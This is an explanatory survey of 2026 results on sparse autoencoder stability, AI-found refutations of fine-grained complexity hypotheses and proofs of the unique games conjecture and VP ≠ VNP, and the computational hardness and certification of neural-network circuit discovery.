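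Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The features that rarely reappeared together covered much the same region of activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Removing these unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. This suggests that they matter little on ordinary text, but a feature with little average effect could still matter in the rare situations that concern safety researchers.

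Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, compare this instability to earlier results on disentanglement. They call a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same features and almost the same codes, apart from the features' order and sign. A code records which features are active on an input, and how strongly. The definition does not require the features to be the true ones, since nobody can check that in a real model. But if two runs give conflicting accounts of a network's mechanism, at least one must be wrong.

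They prove that learning the same features every time does not guarantee the same codes. Suppose the features are four directions on a map: east, north, northeast and southeast. A point three units east and one unit north is the sum of 3 east and 1 north, but also of about 2.8 northeast and 1.4 southeast. Both codes use two features and reproduce the point exactly.

Their positive theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the features active on any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that features occur in varied combinations and strengths, and that the reconstruction is accurate. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a related result for networks trained with labels. Suppose at most k factors are active at once, and no two combinations of that many factors look the same after the network compresses them. If the network also has enough neurons for what the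 labels depend on, its optimal activations contain enough information to recover every factor. With too few neurons, the best network generally distorts the factors nonlinearly, and this guarantee no longer holds.

These conditions are easier to meet in artificial data. On synthetic data with known features, Nelson and colleagues' best design gave almost identical results between runs. Of the features active in either run, 99.7% were active in both, compared with 11% for a standard sparse autoencoder. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design reached 38%, slightly below the standard design's 40%. A simpler variant that lets features take negative values reached 63%, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the standard design. Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining obstacle for their best design is that it is hard to train.

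## Hardness assumptions refuted and proof barriers avoided in 2026

The disentanglement theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Most theorems about how long a computation must take do depend on one, because nobody knows how to prove strong lower bounds on running time without one. Theorists assume that one well-studied problem is hard and show that others must then be hard too. In October 2026, AI models refuted three of the most widely used assumptions and proved a fourth. A month later they proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about algebraic computation from the late 1970s, partly by a technique whose limits had been clear since 1975.

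### Three assumptions

The assumption that P ≠ NP is too coarse for many purposes. It implies that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps instead of 2ⁿ. For 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ and 2^√n is about a thousand. P ≠ NP also does not help researchers determine whether a known polynomial-time algorithm, such as one that takes n² steps, can be improved. Theorists therefore adopted more precise assumptions.

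Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. The other two assumptions concern 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which asks for the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a network.

| Problem | Hypothesis | Running time found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT with n variables (ETH) | for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps | 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) |
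| 3SUM with n numbers | no algorithm takes n^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0 | n^1.9992 |
| APSP with n nodes | no algorithm takes n^(3−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0 | n^2.9995 |

Reductions carry such a bound from one problem to another. For example, a standard reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a vertex cover problem on a graph of proportional size, so if ETH were true, vertex cover would also need exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of lower bounds are based on ETH.

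The main evidence for the assumptions was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch acknowledged this in a draft from about 2024. After the refutations, he published the draft in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He had another reason to believe P ≠ NP, which he found more convincing, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He wished for a comparable theorem about 3SUM, APSP or ETH, but doubted that one was possible.

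### How the models refuted them

Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm behind the 3SUM and APSP results. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, explain that both problems reduce to computing selected entries in the product of two thin matrices. The usual fast method computes every entry, but Claude's algorithm skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. It modifies a matrix-multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean, a computer proof checker.

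The two had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked dates from 1981. The failures that had supported the assumptions were therefore weak evidence, since experts had come close to the right idea and the mathematics they needed was already in print. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to any fixed odd number of summands, which refuted another hypothesis.

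OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH on October 26, and Anthropic released an independent one soon afterward. Both refutations use algorithms that count the assignments that satisfy a formula. If the conditions in a formula with 100 variables split into two groups of 50 variables each, with none shared, an algorithm can count the solutions for each group and multiply, which takes about 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas do not split like this. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's two methods, which introduces an adjustable number T. The formula is the original one at T = 0, but at certain other values it almost splits into small groups, which makes the total much easier to compute. The total is a polynomial in T, so enough information from the easy values determines it at T = 0.

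Their smallest example has the conditions "a or b" and "b or c". In the second condition, they replace b with (1 − T)b + Tc. They score "x or y" as x + y − xy, multiply the two scores, and add the products over all eight assignments, which gives 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second condition involves only c, so the formula splits. Three assignments of a and b satisfy the first condition and one value of c satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so the total at T = 0 is 5, the correct count. Most of the work goes into computing slopes, because they involve both groups again. OpenAI's best bound comes from its other method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

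OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described such manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. For ETH it chose Ryan Williams of MIT, who recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, the two who had proposed the hypothesis. They worked without pay or a confidentiality agreement, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a report in China Science Daily. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Simpler proofs followed quickly. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a self-contained, 18-page proof by late November, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

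### The size at which the new algorithms win

None of this makes any real problem noticeably easier. With a billion numbers, replacing n² with n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead.

The satisfiability algorithms are further from practical use. According to Anthropic's paper, its bound in terms of the number of clauses (the conditions in the formula) beats trying every assignment only when the logarithm of that number exceeds 8,000. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that the same algorithm would be faster than the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this estimate to 2^(8.6 × 10⁹). In an easier case, with as many clauses as variables, they reduce it from about 2^33,858 clauses to 2^420, which is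 still more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

Dias and Lima considered OpenAI's algorithm on formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees a gain over trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses together exceeds 2^(10⁹). An algorithm can be faster than its proof guarantees, but Majdoddin also showed that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat trying every assignment on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. More careful analysis will therefore not make these methods useful, and the satisfiability solvers that chip designers use are unaffected.

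### What fell

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH. The new running times also refute several assumptions closely related to 3SUM and APSP. The reductions based on these assumptions are still correct, but they no longer show that the target problems are hard. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this does not make those problems easy.

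The Cluster Editing problem is to turn a graph into separate, fully connected groups by adding or deleting at most k edges. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that it has a subexponential algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Other researchers then showed that no such algorithm exists if ETH is true, which seemed to settle the question. For more than a decade, the best running time was about 1.62ᵏ, and anyone who believed ETH had a reason not to look for a subexponential algorithm. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) reopened the question by giving a way to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into a Cluster Editing algorithm whose running time depends on that of the 3-SAT algorithm.

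Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success for fine-grained complexity", the field that studies such reductions. Vassilevska Williams helped build that field, so she is not a neutral judge, but the argument is sound. A reduction from problem A to problem B, published to show that B is hard, also gives a fast algorithm for A once someone finds one for B. One new algorithm therefore sped up many computations, including the comparison of tree-shaped data such as XML documents.

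### What still stands

Refuting ETH does not affect NP-hardness proofs, which do not use it, and P versus NP is still open. China Science Daily called the refutation an important step toward settling that question. Fortnow explains that the step is smaller than it sounds, because solving every NP problem in subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new algorithms are much slower than that. Solving every NP problem in polynomial time would require an even faster algorithm.

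The new algorithms do not speed up every NP-complete problem, because translation into 3-SAT can add too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph with n nodes. The natural translation uses about n log n variables, which gives the new bound an exponent of roughly n√(log n) × log log n. This is worse than trying every subset of nodes, which has an exponent of n. For a similar reason, the new algorithms do not speed up the traveling salesman problem.

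The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, an assumption written FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation of ETH removes that reason to believe the assumption but does not disprove it. FPT ≠ W[1] means that no algorithm can decide in f(k) × nᶜ steps, with c fixed, whether a graph of n nodes contains a clique of k nodes. ETH also ruled out algorithms that take f(k) × n^√k steps, which may now exist. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that the refutation makes a smaller class, M[1], fixed-parameter tractable, but nobody has shown that this class contains clique. Molter also recovered many of the old lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] alone and proved seven more, some slightly weaker than the originals. Theorems on the hardness of circuit discovery rest on P ≠ NP and, in some cases, on FPT ≠ W[1], so the refutation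 of ETH does not disprove their assumptions.

A version of SETH for formulas with clauses of any length is also still open. Backurs and Indyk's proof about edit distance starts from such formulas, so their theorem can be restated with this version as its assumption. The theorem therefore still gives some reason to think computing edit distance is hard, even though the paper's title refers to SETH.

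Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older conjecture for most other ETH-based bounds. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability cannot be solved in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. Brunner and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to ruling out 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for 3-SAT with n variables. Under this hypothesis, vertex cover cannot be solved in 2^(n^0.99) steps, for example, which is only slightly weaker than the old bound. Their proposal responds to a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

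They are right that most of the structure survives. But as before, the evidence for the replacement hypothesis is that nobody has found a better algorithm, and Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses in case it fails. Gasarch suggested assuming that 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps, "at least until AI gives" a slightly faster algorithm.

### The unique games conjecture

One popular assumption turned out to be true. Suppose every node of a network must have one of a fixed number of colors, and for each edge, the color at one end determines the only color allowed at the other. Checking whether all the edges can be satisfied is easy, because choosing one node's color fixes the color of every node connected to it. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks in which almost all the edges can be satisfied from networks in which almost none can. Computational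 Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of this conjecture, formalized in Lean, in early October as one of 722 manuscripts on open problems.

The proof strengthens many conditional results. For example, the simple vertex cover routine described earlier always finds a cover at most twice the smallest size, and theorists had shown that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true. That result now depends only on P ≠ NP. Gasarch counted the proof as one success out of four favorite assumptions.

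### Vardi's warning and Fortnow's reply

The danger of treating assumptions as facts was already clear in 2015, when Backurs and Indyk presented their edit-distance theorem. The *Boston Globe* headline read "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist." Indyk said in Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation* (2015) that it would be more accurate to call the result strong evidence. Ryan Williams, who believed that SETH was false, worried that a funding agency that took the headline seriously would never again pay for work on edit distance. He had tried to refute SETH and failed, but the attempts led him to a faster algorithm for APSP and a breakthrough on the limits of circuits.

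Moshe Vardi generalized the warning in a 2016 editor's letter, *The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions*. Fortnow replied in a Computational Complexity post, *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). By Fortnow's account, Vardi accepted the use of assumptions in research and objected mainly to press coverage that oversold the results, including the claim that algorithms for edit distance could not be improved. Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the unique games conjecture. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, so the assumptions did "point to the extreme hardness" of the problems that depended on them. He also thought inaccurate press was better than none. The commenter ryanw disagreed and feared a "Theory Winter" like the one in AI.

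SETH lasted another ten years, so Fortnow's forecast was reasonable for anyone choosing a project in 2016. His inference was weaker, because the expectation that nobody will soon refute an assumption is better evidence about the available methods than about how hard the problem is. Of the two assumptions he said nobody could be sure of, one is now a theorem and the other is false, and the failure of earlier attempts gave little indication of which would be proved. Vardi's warning looks better after 2026, particularly for readers outside the field, who saw the conclusion without the condition attached to it. There is no record of a funder acting on the *Globe* headline, though, so Williams's fear remains plausible but undocumented.

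Fortnow has long opposed overinterpreting hardness results. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he described NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches, because good tools now solve or approximate many practical cases.

### Theorems about proof methods

Some negative theorems concern proofs themselves. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied P versus NP when every program can consult the same oracle. They constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. This result limits diagonalization, the technique behind Turing's halting proof, which constructs something that differs from what every candidate program computes. Such arguments usually relativize, meaning they work unchanged when programs have an oracle. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP is impossible, because it would also apply with the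 first oracle, where P equals NP.

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a second barrier. Proofs that small circuits cannot compute some function often identify a property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof "natural" if a computer can also test for the property fairly quickly from a table of the function's values. Such a test would distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, and so break cryptography that depends on pseudorandom functions. If that cryptography is secure, which is unproven, no natural proof can show that NP problems need large circuits.

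Each theorem rules out a kind of argument but leaves the goal open. By 1990, researchers had already found ways around the first, with proofs about interactive computation that do not relativize. The second encouraged interest in properties that very few functions have. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began publishing their Geometric Complexity Theory around 2001. It uses algebraic geometry and representation theory to look for such properties in functions with exceptional symmetries. Aaronson's survey *P ?= NP* (2017) devotes about fifteen of its roughly one hundred pages to this programme, including a subsection titled "The Only Way?"

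The programme's first target was the permanent. The permanent of a matrix has the same terms as its determinant, but all with plus signs. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant can be computed with polynomially many additions and multiplications, which places it in the class VP. The permanent is among the hardest problems in VNP, a class that contains VP. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent is not in VP, which would mean that the two classes differ.

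On November 23, 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the conjecture, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix requires at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations. Ignoring the constant, this bound is n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ when n is 2^1,000, and it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The best known method takes far more operations, about 2ⁿ. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof splits into two cases, one using an argument about rank and the other using diagonalization. The proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow could not say what this means for Geometric Complexity Theory.

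Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization. He expects there is also an explanation of how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier, but did not yet know it. The 1975 theorem still holds, since it concerns P and NP and never showed that diagonalization is useless elsewhere or in combination with other ideas. Researchers who turned to algebraic geometry had reasonable grounds to think it might work, but those grounds did not rule out a shorter route.

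The result does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after ETH was refuted, and he raised it to 96% after this result. He would not guess whether a proof would come within a month or take more than a year. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026), Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, because he sees no good approaches. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect predicting that humans would have failed for centuries. The old case for ETH also relied on the lack of a promising method. Fortnow could answer that refuting ETH took one algorithm, whereas proving P ≠ NP means ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm. But proving VP ≠ VNP also required ruling out every small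 circuit of a certain kind, and that problem had been open for almost as long.

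## Proofs that finding circuits and explanations is intractable

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find the shortest explanation of a neural network's decision or the smallest circuit that reproduces its output. Researchers still find circuits in real models with heuristics, which are fast methods without a guarantee. In 2026, two groups added other kinds of guarantees, one for small image classifiers and one for models as large as GPT-2 Small.

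### Three questions about a decision

Many people believe that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. In 2020 Barceló and colleagues tested this belief by comparing how much computation it takes to answer three questions about a model. They imagine a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. The model M receives n features of a paper, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 or 0. For a paper x, an author could ask:

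- Minimum change: does some input that differs from x in at most k features get the opposite decision? Perhaps a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough.
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer features of x settle the decision, whatever values the others take? Perhaps the classifier rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- Counting completions: given the values of some features, for how many settings of the rest does M output 1? This gives the chance of acceptance if the remaining features are random.

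They also considered the easier task of checking a sufficient reason that someone has proposed.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Single-layer perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
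| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches can merge, and no path through them tests the same feature twice. A coNP-complete problem is like an NP-complete one, except that the easily checked evidence is for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. A #P-complete problem asks how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as asking whether any exist.

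Questions about a single-layer perceptron's decisions are easy to answer because its features' contributions add up. Suppose a perceptron accepts a paper if 4a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 5, and all four features are 1, for a total of 10. Switching off the features with the largest weights reverses the decision in the fewest changes. Without a the total is 6, and without a and b it is 3, so at least two features must change. The same ordering gives the smallest sufficient reason. If a and b stay on, the total is at least 7 whatever the values of c and d, and no single feature is enough to reach 5 by itself.

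Counting completions exactly has no such shortcut, because it amounts to counting all the combinations of weights that reach a given total. A polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy for a single-layer perceptron, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer networks. In a decision tree, the path to a decision gives one sufficient reason, but it may include features that make no difference, and finding the shortest reason can require considering many other paths.

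These hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers, so the usual complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues found a difference between the two by treating k as a small parameter. When the weights have few digits, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a certain hierarchy of parameterized classes is strict, as experts expect.

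The results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees and linear models, but they do not settle whether trees are easier to interpret than linear models, since each is easier for one of the questions. The results also measure how hard explanations are to compute, which can differ from how hard they are for people to understand. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a single-layer perceptron with 100,000 inputs, but a person could do little with a reason that lists 40,000 of them. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability.

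Finding features that settle the decision in, for example, 95% of cases is apparently harder than finding features that settle it in all cases, because it requires counting the cases in which a set of features works. Waeldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that the 95% version is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. Sampling can estimate the count, but they also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a set of features reasonably close in size to the smallest unless P = NP.

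### The smallest circuit

Adolfi and colleagues asked similar questions about the inside of a network. They call a circuit sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are removed. A query is local if the circuit must do this on one given input, and global if it must do so on every input. An ablation query is a search for a few neurons whose removal changes the output.

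Deciding whether a network has a local sufficient circuit of at most k neurons is NP-complete, and so is the local ablation query. The global sufficient-circuit query is NP-hard, and even checking a proposed circuit appears difficult, because it must match the network on every possible input.

The proof for local sufficient circuits is a reduction from clique, the problem of finding k nodes in a graph that all have edges to one another. When k is 3, this means finding a triangle. The reduction turns the graph into a network with one input, which is switched on. The input feeds a layer with one neuron per node, all of which fire. The next layer has one neuron per edge, which fires only if the neurons for both of the edge's endpoints fire. For triangles, the output neuron fires if at least three edge neurons fire, so in the full network it fires as long as the graph has at least three edges.

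Suppose a circuit of at most eight neurons makes the output fire. Two of these are the input and the output, and at least three must be edge neurons that fire, so at most three are node neurons. The three edges have all their ends among these three nodes, so they form a triangle. Conversely, every triangle gives a circuit of this size. For larger k, the output needs k(k − 1)/2 firing edge neurons, and the circuit can have at most k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. The same network shows that the global query is hard, because the only other input is "off", where every circuit agrees with the network by not firing.

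### Restrictions that do not help

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many restrictions, such as limiting the network's depth or the circuit's size, do not make the search fixed-parameter tractable, and the clique construction shows why. Its network has four layers, one input and one output, and all its connections can have the same weight. The output's threshold and the circuit's depth, width and size depend only on k. If an algorithm's running time were exponential only in these quantities, it could solve clique in time exponential only in k, contrary to the assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. Only the width of the full network grows with the graph. The search is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is N, the total number of neurons, but only because an algorithm can try all 2ᴺ possible circuits.

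Approximation does not make the search tractable in general either. For many of their queries, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, that come within any chosen percentage of it, or that are only correct with high probability.

Finding a circuit with at most five neurons more than the smallest possible is no easier than finding the smallest one, and the same holds for any other fixed number. This can be shown by combining six copies of the network with an output that fires only if all six fire. If an algorithm finds a circuit for the combined network with at most five extra neurons, at least one copy contains none of the extras, so the part of the circuit in that copy solves the original problem exactly.

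### Easier questions about circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also found queries that a computer can answer quickly. One is to find "gnostic" neurons, which respond strongly to every input in one set, such as pictures of dogs, and weakly to every input in another. A computer can do this by running the network on both sets and checking each neuron's responses. Another is to check whether the output on a given input stays the same no matter which combination of neurons from a chosen list is removed. With a list of 20 neurons, this takes at most 2²⁰ runs, or about a million.

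A third problem is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but has at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, the circuit works at the start and fails when none are left, so at some step removing a neuron turns a working circuit into a failing one. A binary search finds such a step by testing the midpoint and keeping the half in which the change occurs.

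This guarantee is weak, because a network with a single indispensable neuron is a quasi-minimal circuit of itself, no matter how many of its other neurons are useless. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes quasi-minimality from three stronger kinds of minimality, using a toy network that computes the XOR of six components. With inputs x₁ and x₂, the components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. Since equal components cancel out, the network outputs x₂.

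- All six components together are quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ changes the output, although removing v₆ does not.
- The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it. But it survives the removal of v₂ and v₃ together.
- The circuit v₂, v₄ is subset-minimal, because no smaller part of it works.
- The circuit v₁ is cardinally minimal, because no working circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

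Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their hardness results should not stop people from trying to interpret real models, because researchers can choose more modest queries that still yield useful circuits. Some of the hard queries can also be translated into problems with better-understood heuristics. This is reasonable, but researchers still have to decide how much of a circuit's usefulness a weaker definition preserves. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit that includes nearly the whole model would not help anyone understand it.

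### The size of the search in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons. Researchers usually search for circuits among the connections between these parts instead of among single neurons. If each head has three separate inputs, and every part can receive the output of every earlier part, there are 32,491 connections, or edges. That gives 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. A computer that had tested a trillion circuits per second since the Big Bang would by now have tested every possible circuit in a graph of about 98 edges.

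Heuristics avoid this by testing very few circuits. The standard greedy method starts with the whole model, tries removing each edge once, and drops those whose removal has little effect. On GPT-2 Small this takes 32,491 tests. Repeating the process until no single remaining edge can be dropped takes at most about 530 million tests, while the binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit takes 15. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters and keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

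*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) used EAP-IG as a baseline on GPT-2 Small. In one task, the model has to continue a phrase like "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. EAP-IG found a circuit with 4% of the edges, about 1,300, that did this perfectly. In another, the model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For this task, EAP-IG needed 30% of the edges, nearly 10,000.

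These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern the smallest circuit. Anani and colleagues then found circuits with the same accuracy for the two tasks, using 1% and 13% of the edges. EAP-IG's circuits were therefore far from the smallest, and nobody knows how much smaller a circuit could be.

### Proving that a circuit matches the network

A circuit that matches the network on some sample inputs may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to rule out such failures within a small neighborhood of each input. They join the network to a copy of the circuit, give both the same input, and have the verifier prove that their output scores never differ by more than a set tolerance. The greedy method removes a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

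They compared this with the same greedy method run with tests on sampled inputs instead. The components were single neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. For each data set, they made 100 circuits with each method and measured what share stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighborhood.

| Images | Sampling: time | Sampling: components | Sampling: share robust | Proof: time | Proof: components |
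|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the circuits found by proof were robust, as the method guarantees. They needed at most about three more components on average, but finding them took thousands of times longer. The sampled circuits often failed, and this is the more worrying result because most researchers rely on sampling.

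Researchers often set the neurons outside a circuit to zero or to their average, and the circuit may work only with that choice. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved that some circuits keep working when the outside neurons take any values that inputs in a given region could produce. Of the circuits found with zeros or averages, 33% to 63% passed this stricter test, depending on the data set and on which of the two was used.

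They also show that a single greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property they call monotonicity. They prove that monotonicity holds if three conditions are met: the circuit passes both kinds of robustness test, the region for the outside neurons includes the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs could also have come from a single input. The last condition is demanding. It fails, for example, when two neurons compute the same thing, because a mixture can give them different values and no single input can.

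Under monotonicity, Hadad and colleagues can sometimes find the smallest working circuit. A blocking set is a group of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest working circuit is therefore the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set. Finding such a set is NP-complete, but modern solvers often manage it. Hadad and colleagues listed only the blocking sets with up to three members, so the smallest set that covers those gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit was that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. Engineers use satisfiability solvers on chips in the same way. The results show that some trained networks are not hard cases, but these networks are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

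### Proving that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues offer a different guarantee, which lets them work with larger models. Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can change the circuit. Their method runs an existing discovery method on 1,000 random selections of the examples and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. It keeps components that appear nearly every time, rejects those that almost never appear, and leaves the rest undecided and out of the circuit.

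A theorem turns these frequencies into a guarantee. Suppose each example has probability p of being left out of a selection, and a decision about a component requires agreement in more than a share τ of selections. Then, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements of examples, where r is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p,

rounded down. For images they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. With larger sets of examples they reached 59 changes. Because the runs can share much of their computation, the whole procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as running the discovery method once.

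On ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and were 95% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the baseline circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the baseline circuits were 60% accurate.

The full network scored only 78% on the ordinary photographs and 7% on the difficult ones, so a circuit that scores 94% on the difficult ones does not reproduce the model's behavior. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles, because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A high-scoring circuit may still show which components detect crocodiles, but someone investigating the model's mistakes would need a circuit that makes the same mistakes.

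Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a method that always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable. The guarantee is useful only with evidence that the circuit does the task, which here comes from ordinary testing. Anani and colleagues warn that people could misread certified explanations as complete accounts of a model.

### Choosing an easier model

Another way to get guarantees is to build a model for which the hard questions are easy to answer. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input feature and adds up their outputs. The method for finding the smallest sufficient reason in a single-layer perceptron works here too. It calculates how far changing each feature could lower the total, then fixes the features with the largest possible drops until changing the rest can no longer reverse the decision. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*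 (2026) concerns models of this type. Their limitation is that features cannot interact, so they cannot compute XOR from two inputs, for the same reason that a single threshold unit cannot.

### Whether the theorems apply to trained networks

Most of these theorems assume only that P ≠ NP, which few experts doubt. The ones about shallow networks and small circuits assume that FPT ≠ W[1], a stronger assumption. The results about multilayer perceptrons also hold for any class of models that includes them. A transformer can compute the same function as a multilayer perceptron if its attention heads contribute nothing, so the worst-case results apply to transformers too.

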